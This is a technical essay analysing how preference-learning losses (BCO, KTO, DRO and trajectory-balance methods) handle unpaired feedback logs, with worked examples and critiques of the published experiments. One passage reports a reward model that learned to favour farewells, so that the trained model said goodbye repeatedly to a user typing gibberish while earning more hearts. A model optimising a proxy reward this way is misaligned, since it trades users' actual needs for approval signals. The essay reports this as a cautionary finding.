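Jung and colleagues start from their bound on the DPO loss, which holds for a triple of a prompt, a good response and a bad response. Averaging the bound over triples gives one term for the good responses and one for the bad. A developer can compute the two terms from separate records only if both sets of records come from the same distribution of triples. In a log they don't, so Jung and colleagues weight the thumbs-down records to match the distribution of prompts in the thumbs-up records.

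A small text-embedding model first turns each prompt, without its response, into a vector. A logistic regression then learns to predict from this vector whether the record has a thumbs-up. If its predicted probability is p(x), the weight is

w(x) = p(x)/(1 − p(x)),

and the BCO loss becomes

−E_up[log σ(s − δ)] − E_down[w(x) log σ(−(s − δ))].

Thumbs-up records keep a weight of 1. In the invented log, a classifier that has learned the two prompt types gives these weights:

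| Prompt type | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | w(x) | Weighted thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 80 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Coding | 20 | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |

Each type now has equal weight on thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so moving the scores by type no longer helps. Moving them from zero to ±1.39 would raise the average weighted loss from 0.693 to 0.916.

The method relies on two assumptions. One is that the classes are the same size. By Bayes' rule,

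p(x)/(1 − p(x)) = [p⁺(x)/p⁻(x)] × (n⁺/n⁻),

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the distributions of prompts in the two classes and n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of records. The weight should be the density ratio p⁺(x)/p⁻(x), and the classifier's odds equal it only when n⁺ = n⁻. With ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, all the weights come out ten times too small for a loss that averages each class separately, as the formula above does. (In a loss that simply sums over all records, the extra factor happens to balance the classes.)

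The other assumption is that the two distributions differ only through the prompt:

p⁺(y_w, y_l | x) = p⁻(y_w, y_l | x).

For a given prompt, the good and bad responses behind a thumbs-up record must have the same distribution as those behind a thumbs-down record. This assumption fails if, for example, the people who click thumbs-down on coding answers are mostly experts and those who click thumbs-up are mostly beginners with different tastes. No weight that depends only on the prompt can correct for this. We can't detect the failure from the log either, because each record contains only one of the two responses in its triple.

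### An offset in disguise

Jung and colleagues present the weights as a correction to the data. We can also read them as a separate offset for each prompt. Suppose, as before, that r(x,y) is the log-odds that a user approves of a response. Multiplying the thumbs-down records by w(x) divides the odds by w(x), so the classifier now fits

s(x,y) − δ = r(x,y) − log w(x).

Apart from δ, log w(x) appears where V*(x) should be. The term log w(x) is the log-odds that a logged response to the prompt gets a thumbs-up. In the invented log, it equals V*(x), so reweighting solves the problem there.

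When responses to a prompt differ in quality, the match is only approximate. This example uses β = 1 and the two prompts from the BCO section. Responses to the lenient prompt have approval rates of 95% and 73%, and responses to the strict prompt have rates of 27% and 5%. The averages are 84% and 16%, so log w(x) is 1.67 for the lenient prompt and −1.67 for the strict one, while V*(x) is 2.43 and −1.57. The table shows the scores that minimize each loss with δ = 0.

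| Response | Correct score | Shared δ | Shared δ with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient prompt, good | 0.57 | 3.00 | 1.33 |
| Lenient prompt, bad | −1.43 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| Strict prompt, good | 0.57 | −1.00 | 0.67 |
| Strict prompt, bad | −1.43 | −3.00 | −1.33 |

With the weights, all four responses move in the right direction, though the scores are still 0.76 too high on the lenient prompt and 0.11 too high on the strict one. δ is one number for the whole dataset, so it can remove what these errors have in common but not the difference between them.

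The remaining error tends to be in the safer direction. If the reference policy generated the logged responses and β is 1 or less, log w(x) can't exceed V*(x), so with δ = 0 any error in the offset pushes the model toward imitating those responses. But V*(x) changes with β while the weights stay fixed. At β = 0.1, the scores would be 1.26 and 0.60 too high, and errors of that size matter much more when β is small.

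Other limits come from the classifier, which takes only an embedding of the prompt as input. It can learn that coding prompts get few thumbs-up without learning which coding prompts are hard. A more powerful classifier could be worse, because when each prompt occurs once, it could memorize the labels, and the weights on the thumbs-down records would all go to zero.

Reweighting also changes how much each kind of prompt counts in training. In the invented log, writing and coding each had 100 records. After reweighting, writing has a total weight of 160 and coding 40. Thumbs-down records now count least on the kinds of prompt where the model does worst, and a kind of prompt that never gets a thumbs-up drops out of training almost entirely. A developer who cares most about prompts the model handles poorly could instead weight the thumbs-up records by 1/w(x), which would match them to the thumbs-down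 prompts.

### BCO's experiments with mismatched prompts

To test the weights, Jung and colleagues built training sets whose mismatch they could control. They used two groups of prompts in UltraFeedback, one from ShareGPT (people's conversations with ChatGPT) and one from FLAN (a collection of instruction tasks). For some prompts, they kept both the chosen and rejected responses. For the rest, they kept only the chosen response if the prompt came from ShareGPT and only the rejected one if it came from FLAN.

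The researchers varied the share of records, b, that came from prompts with both responses. At b = 0, the prompt group determines the label, while at b = 1 the data are ordinary pairs. A share 1 − b/2 of the ShareGPT records have a thumbs-up, and the same share of the FLAN records have a thumbs-down. At b = 25%, thumbs-up therefore outnumber thumbs-down 7 to 1 in ShareGPT, and the ratio is reversed in FLAN. The total numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down are always equal, which satisfies the first assumption and prevents class imbalance from affecting the result.

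With StableLM-2-1.6B at b = 25%, KTO and BCO without the weights both scored below the fine-tuned starting model on one of the two tasks, while the reweighted version did not. Training made the model worse at a task even though the records contained correct labels, as we would expect from the invented log. The design is artificial because a classifier can easily tell a ShareGPT conversation from a FLAN exercise. In a real log, the boundary between prompts the model handles well and prompts it handles badly would be far less clear.

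A second set of experiments resembles a log more closely. UltraFeedback contains responses from several models, and Jung and colleagues made separate datasets from the responses of Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-2-70b-chat and gpt-3.5-turbo. They counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and any lower score as a thumbs-down. The mismatch arises naturally in these datasets because each model is better at some prompts than at others. On the gpt-3.5-turbo data, the researchers added the two parts of BCO separately and used GPT-4 as the judge.

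| Loss | Win-rate result |
|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 12.18% |
| With the reward shift | 13.75% |
| With reweighting | 14.84% |
| With both | 16.16% |

Alone, reweighting added 2.66 points and the shift added 1.57. Together they added 3.98, close to the sum, as we'd expect if they correct different errors. The differences are small, though, and another random seed could change the order of neighboring rows.

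Across the three datasets, BCO worked with both StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B, while KTO failed with StableLM. The learning rate may account for some of KTO's poor results. Jung and colleagues used the same hyperparameters in all experiments, and Ethayarajh and colleagues find that KTO usually needs a learning rate two to ten times as high as DPO's. But a learning rate that is too low would normally leave a model close to where it started, so it explains less well why results fell below the starting model's, as in the experiment at b = 25%.

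Later descriptions of BCO often leave out reweighting. The abstract of the 2025 version by Jung and colleagues presents the reward shift but doesn't mention matching the prompts. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, which compares KTO and BCO in an appendix, describes BCO with δ alone. Someone who learned the method from these descriptions could easily train on logged data without reweighting, which was designed for that kind of data.

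### KTO's experiments with imbalanced labels

The KTO paper has its own evidence that the method can handle realistic feedback. It concerns the class weights λ_D and λ_U. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that

1 ≤ (λ_D n_D)/(λ_U n_U) ≤ 3/2,

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down records. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, this means λ_U = 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They found the range by experiment and suggest going below it for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more than producing good ones.

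The choice can matter a lot. The table shows their results for Zephyr-β-SFT on balanced data with λ_U = 1.

| λ_D | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

A value of 1.33 is inside the recommended range, yet it costs 7.2 points on BBH compared with 1.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested how much imbalance KTO tolerates by randomly discarding a growing share of the thumbs-up records and training Llama-7B on the rest. With 90% of those records discarded and λ_D set to 13.33, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the complete pairs. DPO was a fairly weak baseline at this size, because in the same paper's comparison of alignment methods, models of up to 7 billion parameters gained virtually nothing from alignment over fine-tuning alone.

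Another experiment trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and rated by volunteers. Only one response was kept per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the responses that would have served as fine-tuning targets.

| Training | Win rate (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% ± 3.7 |
| DPO | 60.0% ± 3.7 |
| KTO, all responses | 65.2% ± 3.6 |
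| KTO, one response per prompt | 63.1% ± 3.6 |

KTO lost little from training without pairs. With one response per prompt and 28% of the data, it matched DPO, and its lead was within the margin of error.

Jindal and colleagues ran a similar test of imbalance on diffusion language models, with λ_D n_D = λ_U n_U. Removing thumbs-up records hurt performance much more than removing thumbs-down records. This is consistent with the Llama-7B result, because KTO can perform worse when good examples are scarce and still beat DPO.

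None of these experiments creates a mismatch between prompts, because the researchers removed records regardless of prompt. If we start with 100 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down for each prompt type and discard 90% of the thumbs-up at random, each type will have about 10 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down left.

| Log | Writing, up / down | Coding, up / down | Total, up / down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance without mismatch | 10 / 100 | 10 / 100 | 20 / 200 |
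| Mismatch without imbalance | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 100 / 100 |

In the first log, the label is rare, but its frequency doesn't depend on the prompt type, so setting λ_D = 10 restores the balance for both types. In the second log, the totals are equal, so the recommended rule allows λ_D = λ_U = 1, and KTO pushes writing responses up and coding responses down regardless of their quality. Changing the weights reduces the imbalance for one type but increases it for the other. With λ_D = 4, the pushes on coding responses balance at the start of training, but those on writing responses are sixteen to one in favor of imitation.

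Keeping one response per prompt also doesn't reproduce a mismatched log. The labels in the KTO experiments come from comparisons within a prompt, so a hard question yields a "good" response just as an easy one does. If the response to keep is chosen at random, hard and easy prompts are still about equally likely to contribute a thumbs-up. A user log doesn't have this balance built in, since people can click thumbs-down on every answer to a hard question.

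The same caution applies to newer results. Karouzos and colleagues train KTO on one domain and test it on another, such as engineering questions and then cooking questions, but they make the labels by splitting pairs, so the good and bad labels come from the same prompts. *Bathys* (2026), a report on training search agents, found KTO stronger and more stable than DPO on labelled search attempts. But DPO could use the same pool as chosen and rejected pairs, which suggests that much of it had good and bad attempts at the same task.

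### What logged feedback looks like

The best public description of such data comes from Han and colleagues at Meta. Hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left one to end a conversation warmly. Users also tended not to react positively to refusals, even correct ones. This is worrying for a direct method with a shared offset, because nearly every record with a dangerous request would have a label of 0. Training would then make the logged refusals less likely, and nothing in those records would determine what should replace them.

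Han and colleagues avoided part of the problem by training a separate reward model. A classifier that reads the prompt can predict more hearts for every response to a companionship prompt. They then generated four responses per prompt and trained on the selected one. An error shared by all four doesn't affect which one is selected, just as it cancels in a pairwise loss.

Errors that follow the response don't cancel, and some of them originate in the conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, presumably in part because they come at the end of pleasant conversations. The reward model learned to give farewells themselves higher scores. As Han and colleagues put more weight on the reward model, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%. The model trained with the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a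 user who was typing gibberish. It earned 28% more hearts in a live test, but its average score from a separate helpfulness model fell from 1.53 to 1.28.

They also checked whether unpaired labels were enough to train a reward model. They randomly deleted one response from each pair in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and fitted a classifier to the rest. When ranking two responses to the same prompt, it was only 3% less accurate than a model trained on full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. The test shows that a reward model can be trained without pairs, but it doesn't reproduce the clustering in Meta's own log, because random deletion again leaves label and prompt uncorrelated.

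*CausalRM*, which trains reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes, points out a further difficulty. Users mostly rate responses they feel strongly about, so the rated responses differ from those the reward model will have to judge in use. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* adds that logs of implicit feedback contain positive signals and unlabelled responses but no reliable negatives. BCO's weights match the prompts of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down records to each other, but don't match either set to the far larger number of conversations in which nobody clicked.

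Personalization is an extreme case of this mismatch. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* treats one user's data as positive and other users' data as negative, so the label depends on whose data it is, not on quality. A plain classifier would then penalize skills that every user needs, such as answering the question correctly. The paper's method, C-BPO, instead treats the other users' data as an unlabelled mixture of good and bad, and derives a corrected loss from that assumption. Luo and colleagues use click weights with KTO to correct for generous and stingy users, much as BCO's weights correct for easy and hard prompts.

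## Learning the prompt constant with a value function

BCO's weights adjust for a prompt's difficulty indirectly, through a classifier that predicts how often users approve. Direct Reward Optimization (DRO) learns the prompt constant itself. A second neural network, V, reads the prompt and outputs a number. Training adjusts this network and the language model together to minimize

L(π, V) = ½ E[(r(x,y) − V(x) − s(x,y))²],

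where the average runs over the prompts in the data and over responses from the distribution μ(y|x) that produced the log. Richemond and colleagues use the name DRO for any method that enforces r = s + V*, and DRO-V for the version with a learned value network. Unlike KTO and BCO, DRO accepts any numerical reward.

### Why the optimum is unique

Theorem 1 of the DRO paper states that the optimal policy and the true prompt constant together minimize this loss, and that they are the only pair that does if the data cover the same responses as the reference policy.

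The proof starts from the fact that a squared loss can't be negative. At π = π* and V = V*, the loss is zero because r = s + V* holds for every response, so this pair is a global optimum. Now take any other pair, π̃ and Ṽ, with zero loss. Its residual r − Ṽ − s must be zero for every response that μ can produce. If those are the same responses that π_ref can produce, then for all of them

π̃(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / exp(Ṽ(x)/β).

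The probabilities on the left sum to 1, so the denominator must equal Z(x). Therefore Ṽ(x) = V*(x) and π̃ = π*.

No term in the loss ties V to the normalizer. They are tied because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1, and any V other than V* would imply a different total. Richemond and colleagues point out that this lets a developer update the two networks independently, with no extra constraint to keep them consistent.

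The argument fails when the data cover only some of the responses, because the policy can then give the missing probability to responses outside the data. Suppose the log has a single response y to a prompt. The policy can't give it a probability above 1, so its score is at most −β log π_ref(y|x), and a perfect fit requires only that

V(x) ≥ r(x,y) + β log π_ref(y|x).

A response of 200 tokens might have a log-probability of −200 under the reference policy. At β = 1, any V(x) above r − 200 would then fit perfectly, each with a different normalized policy, so normalization places almost no constraint on V(x).

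### The two updates

Write e = r − V − s for the residual on one record. Gradient descent moves the value network's parameters φ in the direction

e ∇V_φ(x),

and the language model's parameters θ in the direction

β e ∇log π_θ(y|x).

The same residual trains both networks. When a response earns more than V + s, training raises the prompt's value and makes the response more likely. A high reward can mean that the prompt is easy or that the response is good, and each network's update accounts for part of the excess.

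For a fixed policy, V converges to the average of r − s in the data. Take the hard prompt from before, with β = 0.5, a 10% success rate and responses from the reference policy. All scores start at zero, so V first heads for the average reward, 0.1. As the policy changes, V's target becomes

E_π_ref[r] + β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

At the optimal policy, the second term is 0.147, which brings the total to 0.247, the correct prompt constant. V is therefore too low early in training, but this does little harm at the start because the data still match the policy.

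Richemond and colleagues split the policy's update into two parts:

β [(r − V) ∇log π_θ − (β/2) ∇(log[π_θ/π_ref])²].

The first part looks like an ordinary policy gradient with V as the baseline, though V is more than a baseline when the responses are off-policy, as explained earlier. The second part pulls the log-ratio of each logged response toward zero. It replaces the KL penalty, but its average gradient matches the penalty's only when the responses come from the current policy.

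In practice they also multiply the policy's update by 1/β, which removes the β in front of the bracket. They found this worked better, and suspect that without the rescaling the loss is much more sensitive to one set of parameters than to the other. With separate networks, the rescaling doesn't change the optimum, because each gradient is still zero in the same place.

One training step of DRO-V then goes as follows:

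1. Sample a batch of prompts, responses and rewards from the log.
2. Compute each response's probability under the model and the reference policy, and each prompt's value under V.
3. Update the model along e ∇log π_θ and the value network along e ∇V_φ.

Training needs no new responses and no reward model. The paper's printed algorithm omits the factor of β that multiplies the squared penalty in the loss, so an implementation should follow the loss. The omission makes no difference at the default β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it makes the penalty ten times too strong.

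### What happens with one response per prompt

Suppose every prompt in the log occurs once and V is flexible enough to take any value on each prompt. For any policy at all, we can set

V(x_i) = r_i − s(x_i,y_i)

on every record. All the residuals are then zero, and so are both gradients. The untrained policy qualifies too: its scores are zero, so V only has to memorize the rewards. Training could reach a perfect loss without changing the language model.

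Richemond and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, which is our own, but their appendix contains most of the ingredients. They ask whether DRO could do without a value network by solving for the best V and substituting it into the loss. The best V(x) is the average of r − s for that prompt, so what remains is half the variance within each prompt:

L(π) = ½ E_x[Var_μ(r − s)].

The variance of any quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws. For two responses y_1 and y_2 from μ, the loss is therefore

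L(π) = ¼ E[(r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2) − s(x,y_1) + s(x,y_2))²].

(The paper's version has ½ instead of ¼ and draws the responses from π instead of μ. Both appear to be slips.)

This is a pairwise loss, and V*(x) cancels in it. Richemond and colleagues note that replacing the reward difference with a preference label gives the IPO loss. REBEL, a method that Matrenok and colleagues use as a baseline, fits score differences to reward differences in the same way. So DRO with a completely flexible V learns only from comparisons within a prompt. For n logged responses to a prompt, with d_i = r_i − s_i,

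min_V Σ_i (d_i − V)² = (1/n) Σ_{i<j} (d_i − d_j)².

Forming a pair to learn from takes at least two responses, so with one response the sum is zero. According to the appendix, the policy-only loss is impractical for single-response data because a single sample can't provide an estimate of the variance. But DRO-V has the same problem, since adding a value network doesn't create a second response.

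Theorem 1 is still correct. It concerns the average loss over every response μ could produce, whereas a log contains one sampled response per prompt.

### Learning from similar prompts

DRO-V can learn from such a log only because V is not completely flexible. A network that gives similar values to similar prompts can't match every reward exactly, so the language model has to fit the part of the rewards that V misses.

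To see what this does, suppose V must give one value to a whole group of prompts. The best value is the group's average of r − s, and the remaining loss is half the group's variance. By the law of total variance, that variance is

E[Var(r − s | x)] + Var(E[r − s | x]).

The first term measures differences between responses to the same prompt, which is what we want the policy to learn from. The second measures differences between prompts. At the optimal policy, the first term is zero and the second equals the variance of V* within the group. Training lowers the sum, so it can also shrink the second term by raising scores on easy prompts and lowering them on hard ones. This is the bias from the previous section on a smaller scale. With one response per prompt, we can estimate the sum from the data but not the two terms separately.

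In the invented log from earlier, users approve of 80% of writing responses and 20% of coding responses, and their clicks are random within each type. The table shows the residuals at the start of training for rewards of 0 and 1.

| What V can depend on | Writing, up | Writing, down | Coding, up | Coding, down | Average, writing | Average, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one constant) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
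| Prompt type | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each individual prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training with one constant favors writing responses over coding responses, as before. Learning a value for each type removes this preference on average. Learning a value for each prompt also removes it, but the residuals would then be zero even if some responses were better, so the policy would learn nothing.

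So the value network has to be flexible enough to follow real differences in difficulty but not so flexible that it memorizes individual rewards. Its size, learning rate and training time affect this balance. A developer could limit memorization by splitting the log in half, fitting a value network on each half, and using each network to predict values for the other half. Both networks would need regular updates, because V's target changes with the policy.

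Richemond and colleagues also tested a policy-only variant, DRO-P. It replaces the variance within each prompt with the variance across a batch of different prompts, which amounts to using one constant for the whole batch rather than one per prompt. DRO-P didn't collapse and could beat the starting model, but it performed less well than DRO-V.

### The tests against KTO

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO-V with KTO on UltraFeedback, using T5-L (770 million parameters) and T5-XL (3 billion). T5 processes the prompt with one part of the network and generates the response with another. Both models started from instruction-tuned checkpoints. The researchers then used Google's PaLM 2 to judge which of two responses was better, on five sets of 1,000 test prompts.

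| Comparison | T5-L | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V preferred to the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO preferred to the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V preferred to KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

The reported spread for the direct comparisons is about one point. It reflects differences between the five test sets, so it doesn't show how much a second training run might change the result. DRO-V's lead is also smaller on the larger model, but we can't tell from two model sizes whether it would keep shrinking.

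Both methods depended on β. The table gives win rates against the starting model on T5-L.

| β | DRO-V | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70.5% | 63.5% |
| 1 | 78.9% | 61.9% |
| 5 | 76.6% | 67.5% |

DRO-V at its worst setting did better than KTO at its best. But KTO's best value, 5, was the highest tested, so a higher one might have helped, though 5 is already far above the values that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. DRO-V did worst at β = 0.1, which fits the theory, since an error in V distorts the targets most there. A weak penalty could also hurt for other reasons.

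### Was the comparison fair?

KTO needs yes/no labels, but UltraFeedback has graded rewards, so Richemond and colleagues labeled a response thumbs-up if its reward was above the batch average and thumbs-down if it was below. DRO-V used the full rewards. Some of its advantage may come from this extra information, since KTO got the same label for an excellent response as for one slightly better than average.

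The labels are also noisy. With 32 records per batch and rewards scaled to a variance of 1, the batch average has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so a response close to the overall average can get a thumbs-up in one batch and a thumbs-down in another. If rewards were roughly normal, about one response in seven would be within 0.18 of the average.

Because the threshold ignores the prompt, an easy prompt can have only thumbs-up labels and a hard one only thumbs-down, a mismatch that KTO handles badly. Real logs have the same problem, so in this respect the test is more realistic than KTO experiments with labels derived from pairs. Measuring how much the value network itself contributes would require training DRO-V on the same yes/no labels.

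The bigger gap for our purposes is that UltraFeedback has several responses to each prompt, and Richemond and colleagues note that several records might share a prompt. DRO-V treats the records separately, but its value network can still learn a prompt's level from one response and apply it to another response to the same prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether V generalizes well enough to work when every prompt is new. Keeping a single response per prompt, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did for KTO, would test this directly.

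Length could have affected the judge too. PaLM 2's instructions were to judge how helpful the responses were and how well they fulfilled the request, with no correction for length. In one published example, the task was to label a review "Good Review" or "Bad Review". The KTO model answered with two words, while the DRO-V model wrote a paragraph about the review's mixed tone. Richemond and colleagues think that both helpfulness and concision influenced the judge, but they don't report average lengths.

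### The value network's design

Another experiment varied the architecture. Each T5-L model was trained for 10,000 steps instead of the usual 40,000. The table gives win rates against the starting model.

| | Single value | Multiple values |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks for π and V | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| One shared network | 57.6% | 55.5% |

Sharing one network between V and the policy removed most of the benefit. The shared version computes V from the language model's output scores, so any update to V also changes the policy. Keeping the networks separate avoids this interference but requires more memory and computation.

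With separate networks, PaLM 2 preferred the version with multiple values to the one with a single value 54.9% of the time in a direct comparison. We can't be sure how much of the 4.5-point gain comes from giving each prompt its own constant, because the paper describes the two versions inconsistently. An appendix contrasts a V that ignores its input with one that doesn't, which would make this a test of prompt-specific constants. The main text instead contrasts one value per batch with one value per token. A value per token can change as the response unfolds, and r = s + V*(x) contains no such term.

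The learning rate of the value network V mattered little. With the language model's rate fixed at 10⁻⁴, raising V's rate from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ steadily increased the win rate from 76.8% to 79.1%. If V had been memorizing rewards before the policy could learn from them, we'd expect a higher rate for V to reduce the win rate. It didn't, but memorization is much harder on a dataset with several responses per prompt.

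### Simplicity, stability and a later comparison

Matrenok and colleagues object that DRO loses the simplicity and stability that make direct methods attractive, because it must learn a policy and a value function jointly. They left it out of their experiments for this reason and mention that it has no open implementation. The objection about simplicity is fair, since DPO trains one network and DRO-V trains two. The evidence on stability is mixed. In the original experiments, changing both learning rates together between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ moved the win rate by only half a point.

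Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025) report less favorable results for DRO in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*. They trained DRO, KTO and their own method, RPO, on UltraFeedback, using three Flan-T5 models and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5). RPO estimates the normalizer from several logged responses to each prompt, so it can't be used on single-response data. On the larger models, DRO drifted further and further from the reference policy during training, especially with LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, while RPO stayed close. Faye and colleagues argue that joint optimization is often unstable because errors in the value estimate can bias the policy.

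In their results, DRO still did slightly better than KTO. On a common measure of similarity to the best UltraFeedback responses, DRO scored higher with all six models. When GPT-4o compared each method with RPO on AlpacaEval, DRO lost less often than KTO with all six, by 3 to 4 percentage points. But on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the two methods lost to RPO at nearly the same rate with the larger models. With Mistral, for instance, GPT-4o preferred RPO to KTO 89.8% of the time and RPO to DRO 88.9%.

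These comparisons are indirect, and the settings favored DRO over KTO. Faye and colleagues fixed β at 1 for every method, which was the best value for DRO and the worst for KTO in the original sweep. They also used the same learning rate, 10⁻⁴, for models from 77 million to 8 billion parameters, so poor tuning could explain some of DRO's drift. As developers of a competing method, they had little incentive to tune DRO further. Neither DRO's loss nor KTO's requires several candidate responses per prompt, although they state that both methods do. The variance argument does give a reason why several responses might help DRO.

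Richemond and colleagues say their study is limited in scale and number of tasks, and they call for tests on the largest models. The later comparison extends the evidence from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters on the same training dataset.

### Learned normalizers in reasoning models

Learned normalizers have since spread to reinforcement learning for math and code, through a loss called trajectory balance. It comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to generate objects with probabilities proportional to their rewards. *FlowRL* adds the reference policy and obtains, before its other changes, the loss

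(log Z_φ(x) + log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β)²,

in our notation. This is the DRO loss divided by β² (up to the factor of ½), with V(x)/β as the learned log-normalizer.

However, FlowRL trains on very different data. It samples eight new responses to each prompt and standardizes their rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within each group. It divides the log-ratio by the response's length and reweights responses when the policy has changed since sampling. A small three-layer network computes log Z_φ from the language model's internal representation of the prompt. With Qwen2.5-32B, FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six math benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO.

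In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the learned normalizer contributed to that by replacing log Z_φ with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, which matched the range of the learned values. Training worked just as well.

| Training | Math average, Qwen2.5-7B | Codeforces rating, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.48 | 1314 |
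| FlowRL | 35.63 | 1549 |
| FlowRL with a random normalizer | 36.19 | – |
| GFlowRL | 40.92 | 1646 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the learned normalizer adds little beyond noise. They explain that a newly initialized network can't learn such a complicated quantity in the few hundred updates of a typical run, while the language model needs only small changes.

FlowRL's other settings suggest another reason. For a fixed policy, the best log Z_φ is the group's average of r/β minus the log-ratio. Standardizing sets the average reward to zero on every prompt, and log-ratios per token are usually small, so the network's target is always close to zero and leaves it almost nothing to learn about the prompt. The true log-normalizer is much larger. With half the responses correct and FlowRL's default 1/β of 15, it would be between 14 and 15. But since the responses come from a recent copy of the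 policy, the error in log Z_φ acts mostly as a baseline. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 also matters little next to scaled rewards with a standard deviation of 15.

The random-normalizer result therefore isn't evidence against DRO. When a log has one response per prompt, only V can subtract the prompt's level, and an error in V changes the policy that training aims for.

Liu and colleagues also report that FlowRL's gradient norm exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps, and that FlowRL failed to converge on two larger Qwen3 models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters. Their method, GFlowRL, samples several responses to each prompt and replaces the network with the average of r/β minus the log-ratio over those responses. This average is the best-fitting V from the variance calculation. GFlowRL also limits the influence of outliers by clipping. Without clipping, its math score falls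 from 40.92 to 37.02, so most of its lead over FlowRL depends on clipping rather than on how it handles the normalizer.

The fixed-point proof for GFlowRL resembles Theorem 1. If the loss is zero and the policy has stopped changing, normalization forces the group average to equal log Z(x) and the policy to equal π*. Liu and colleagues note that this describes the desired endpoint and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. The proof also applies only without length normalization. When the log-ratio is divided by length, the tilt toward high rewards grows with the number of tokens, and responses of different lengths no longer share one constant.

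Related losses can also work on older responses. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on math questions with a delay of 50 steps, which made standard GRPO unusable. Every response in such a system still comes from a recent version of the model, and the developer can sample more if the estimate is too noisy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists FlowRL's learned normalizer and an even simpler option, the mean reward of the sampled group.

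## Estimating the normalizer from sampled responses

A developer who can sample from the reference policy and score the samples can estimate V*(x) directly, without training a second network. The sum in Z(x) runs over every possible response, but Matrenok and colleagues point out that we can group the responses by reward. If P(r|x) is the probability that the reference policy's response to x earns the reward r, then

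Z(x) = Σ_r P(r|x) exp(r/β) = E[exp(r/β)].

Statisticians call E[exp(tr)] the moment generating function of r, and Z(x) is its value at t = 1/β. So two prompts with nothing in common have the same normalizer if the reference policy earns the same spread of rewards on both. The estimate is an average over n sampled responses,

Ẑ(x) = (1/n) Σ_i exp(r_i/β),

and β log Ẑ(x) estimates V*(x). The astronomical number of possible responses no longer matters. The difficulty now depends on how far the best rewards lie above the average, measured in units of β.

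### The cost for Gaussian rewards

Suppose the rewards on a prompt are Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Completing the square in the exponent gives

Z(x) = exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so V*(x) = μ + σ²/(2β).

The quantity we average, exp(r/β), then has a lognormal distribution. Its standard deviation is √(exp(σ²/β²) − 1) times its mean, and averaging n samples divides this by √n. A small relative error in Z is an equal absolute error in log Z, so the standard deviation of the estimate is

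std(β log Ẑ) ≈ (β/√n) √(exp(σ²/β²) − 1).

The table works this out for σ = 1.

| β | V* − μ | Reward level that contributes most to Z | Samples for a 10% error in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | μ + 1 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 1 | μ + 2 | 5,400 |
| 0.25 | 2 | μ + 4 | 890 million |
| 0.1 | 5 | μ + 10 | 3 × 10^45 |

The method is practical at β = 1, where a hundred samples give V* to within about 0.13, but infeasible at β = 0.1, a common setting. Matrenok and colleagues estimate that even a reasonable signal-to-noise ratio would then take e^100 samples, which they round to 10^40 (it is closer to 3 × 10^43).

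The formula holds only when n is much larger than exp(σ²/β²), so that Ẑ is already close to Z. For ten samples at β = 0.1, it gives an error of about 10^20, which is impossible because β log Ẑ always lies between the lowest and highest sampled rewards. In practice, the highest reward dominates the average, and the best of ten Gaussian draws is typically about 1.5 above the mean. The estimate is therefore around 1.3 to 1.5 above μ, while the correct value is 5 above it. Repeating the experiment would give similar estimates, so the main problem at this sample size is bias rather than noise. Drawing more samples hardly helps, because only about one response in 10^23 reaches the reward level that contributes most to Z.

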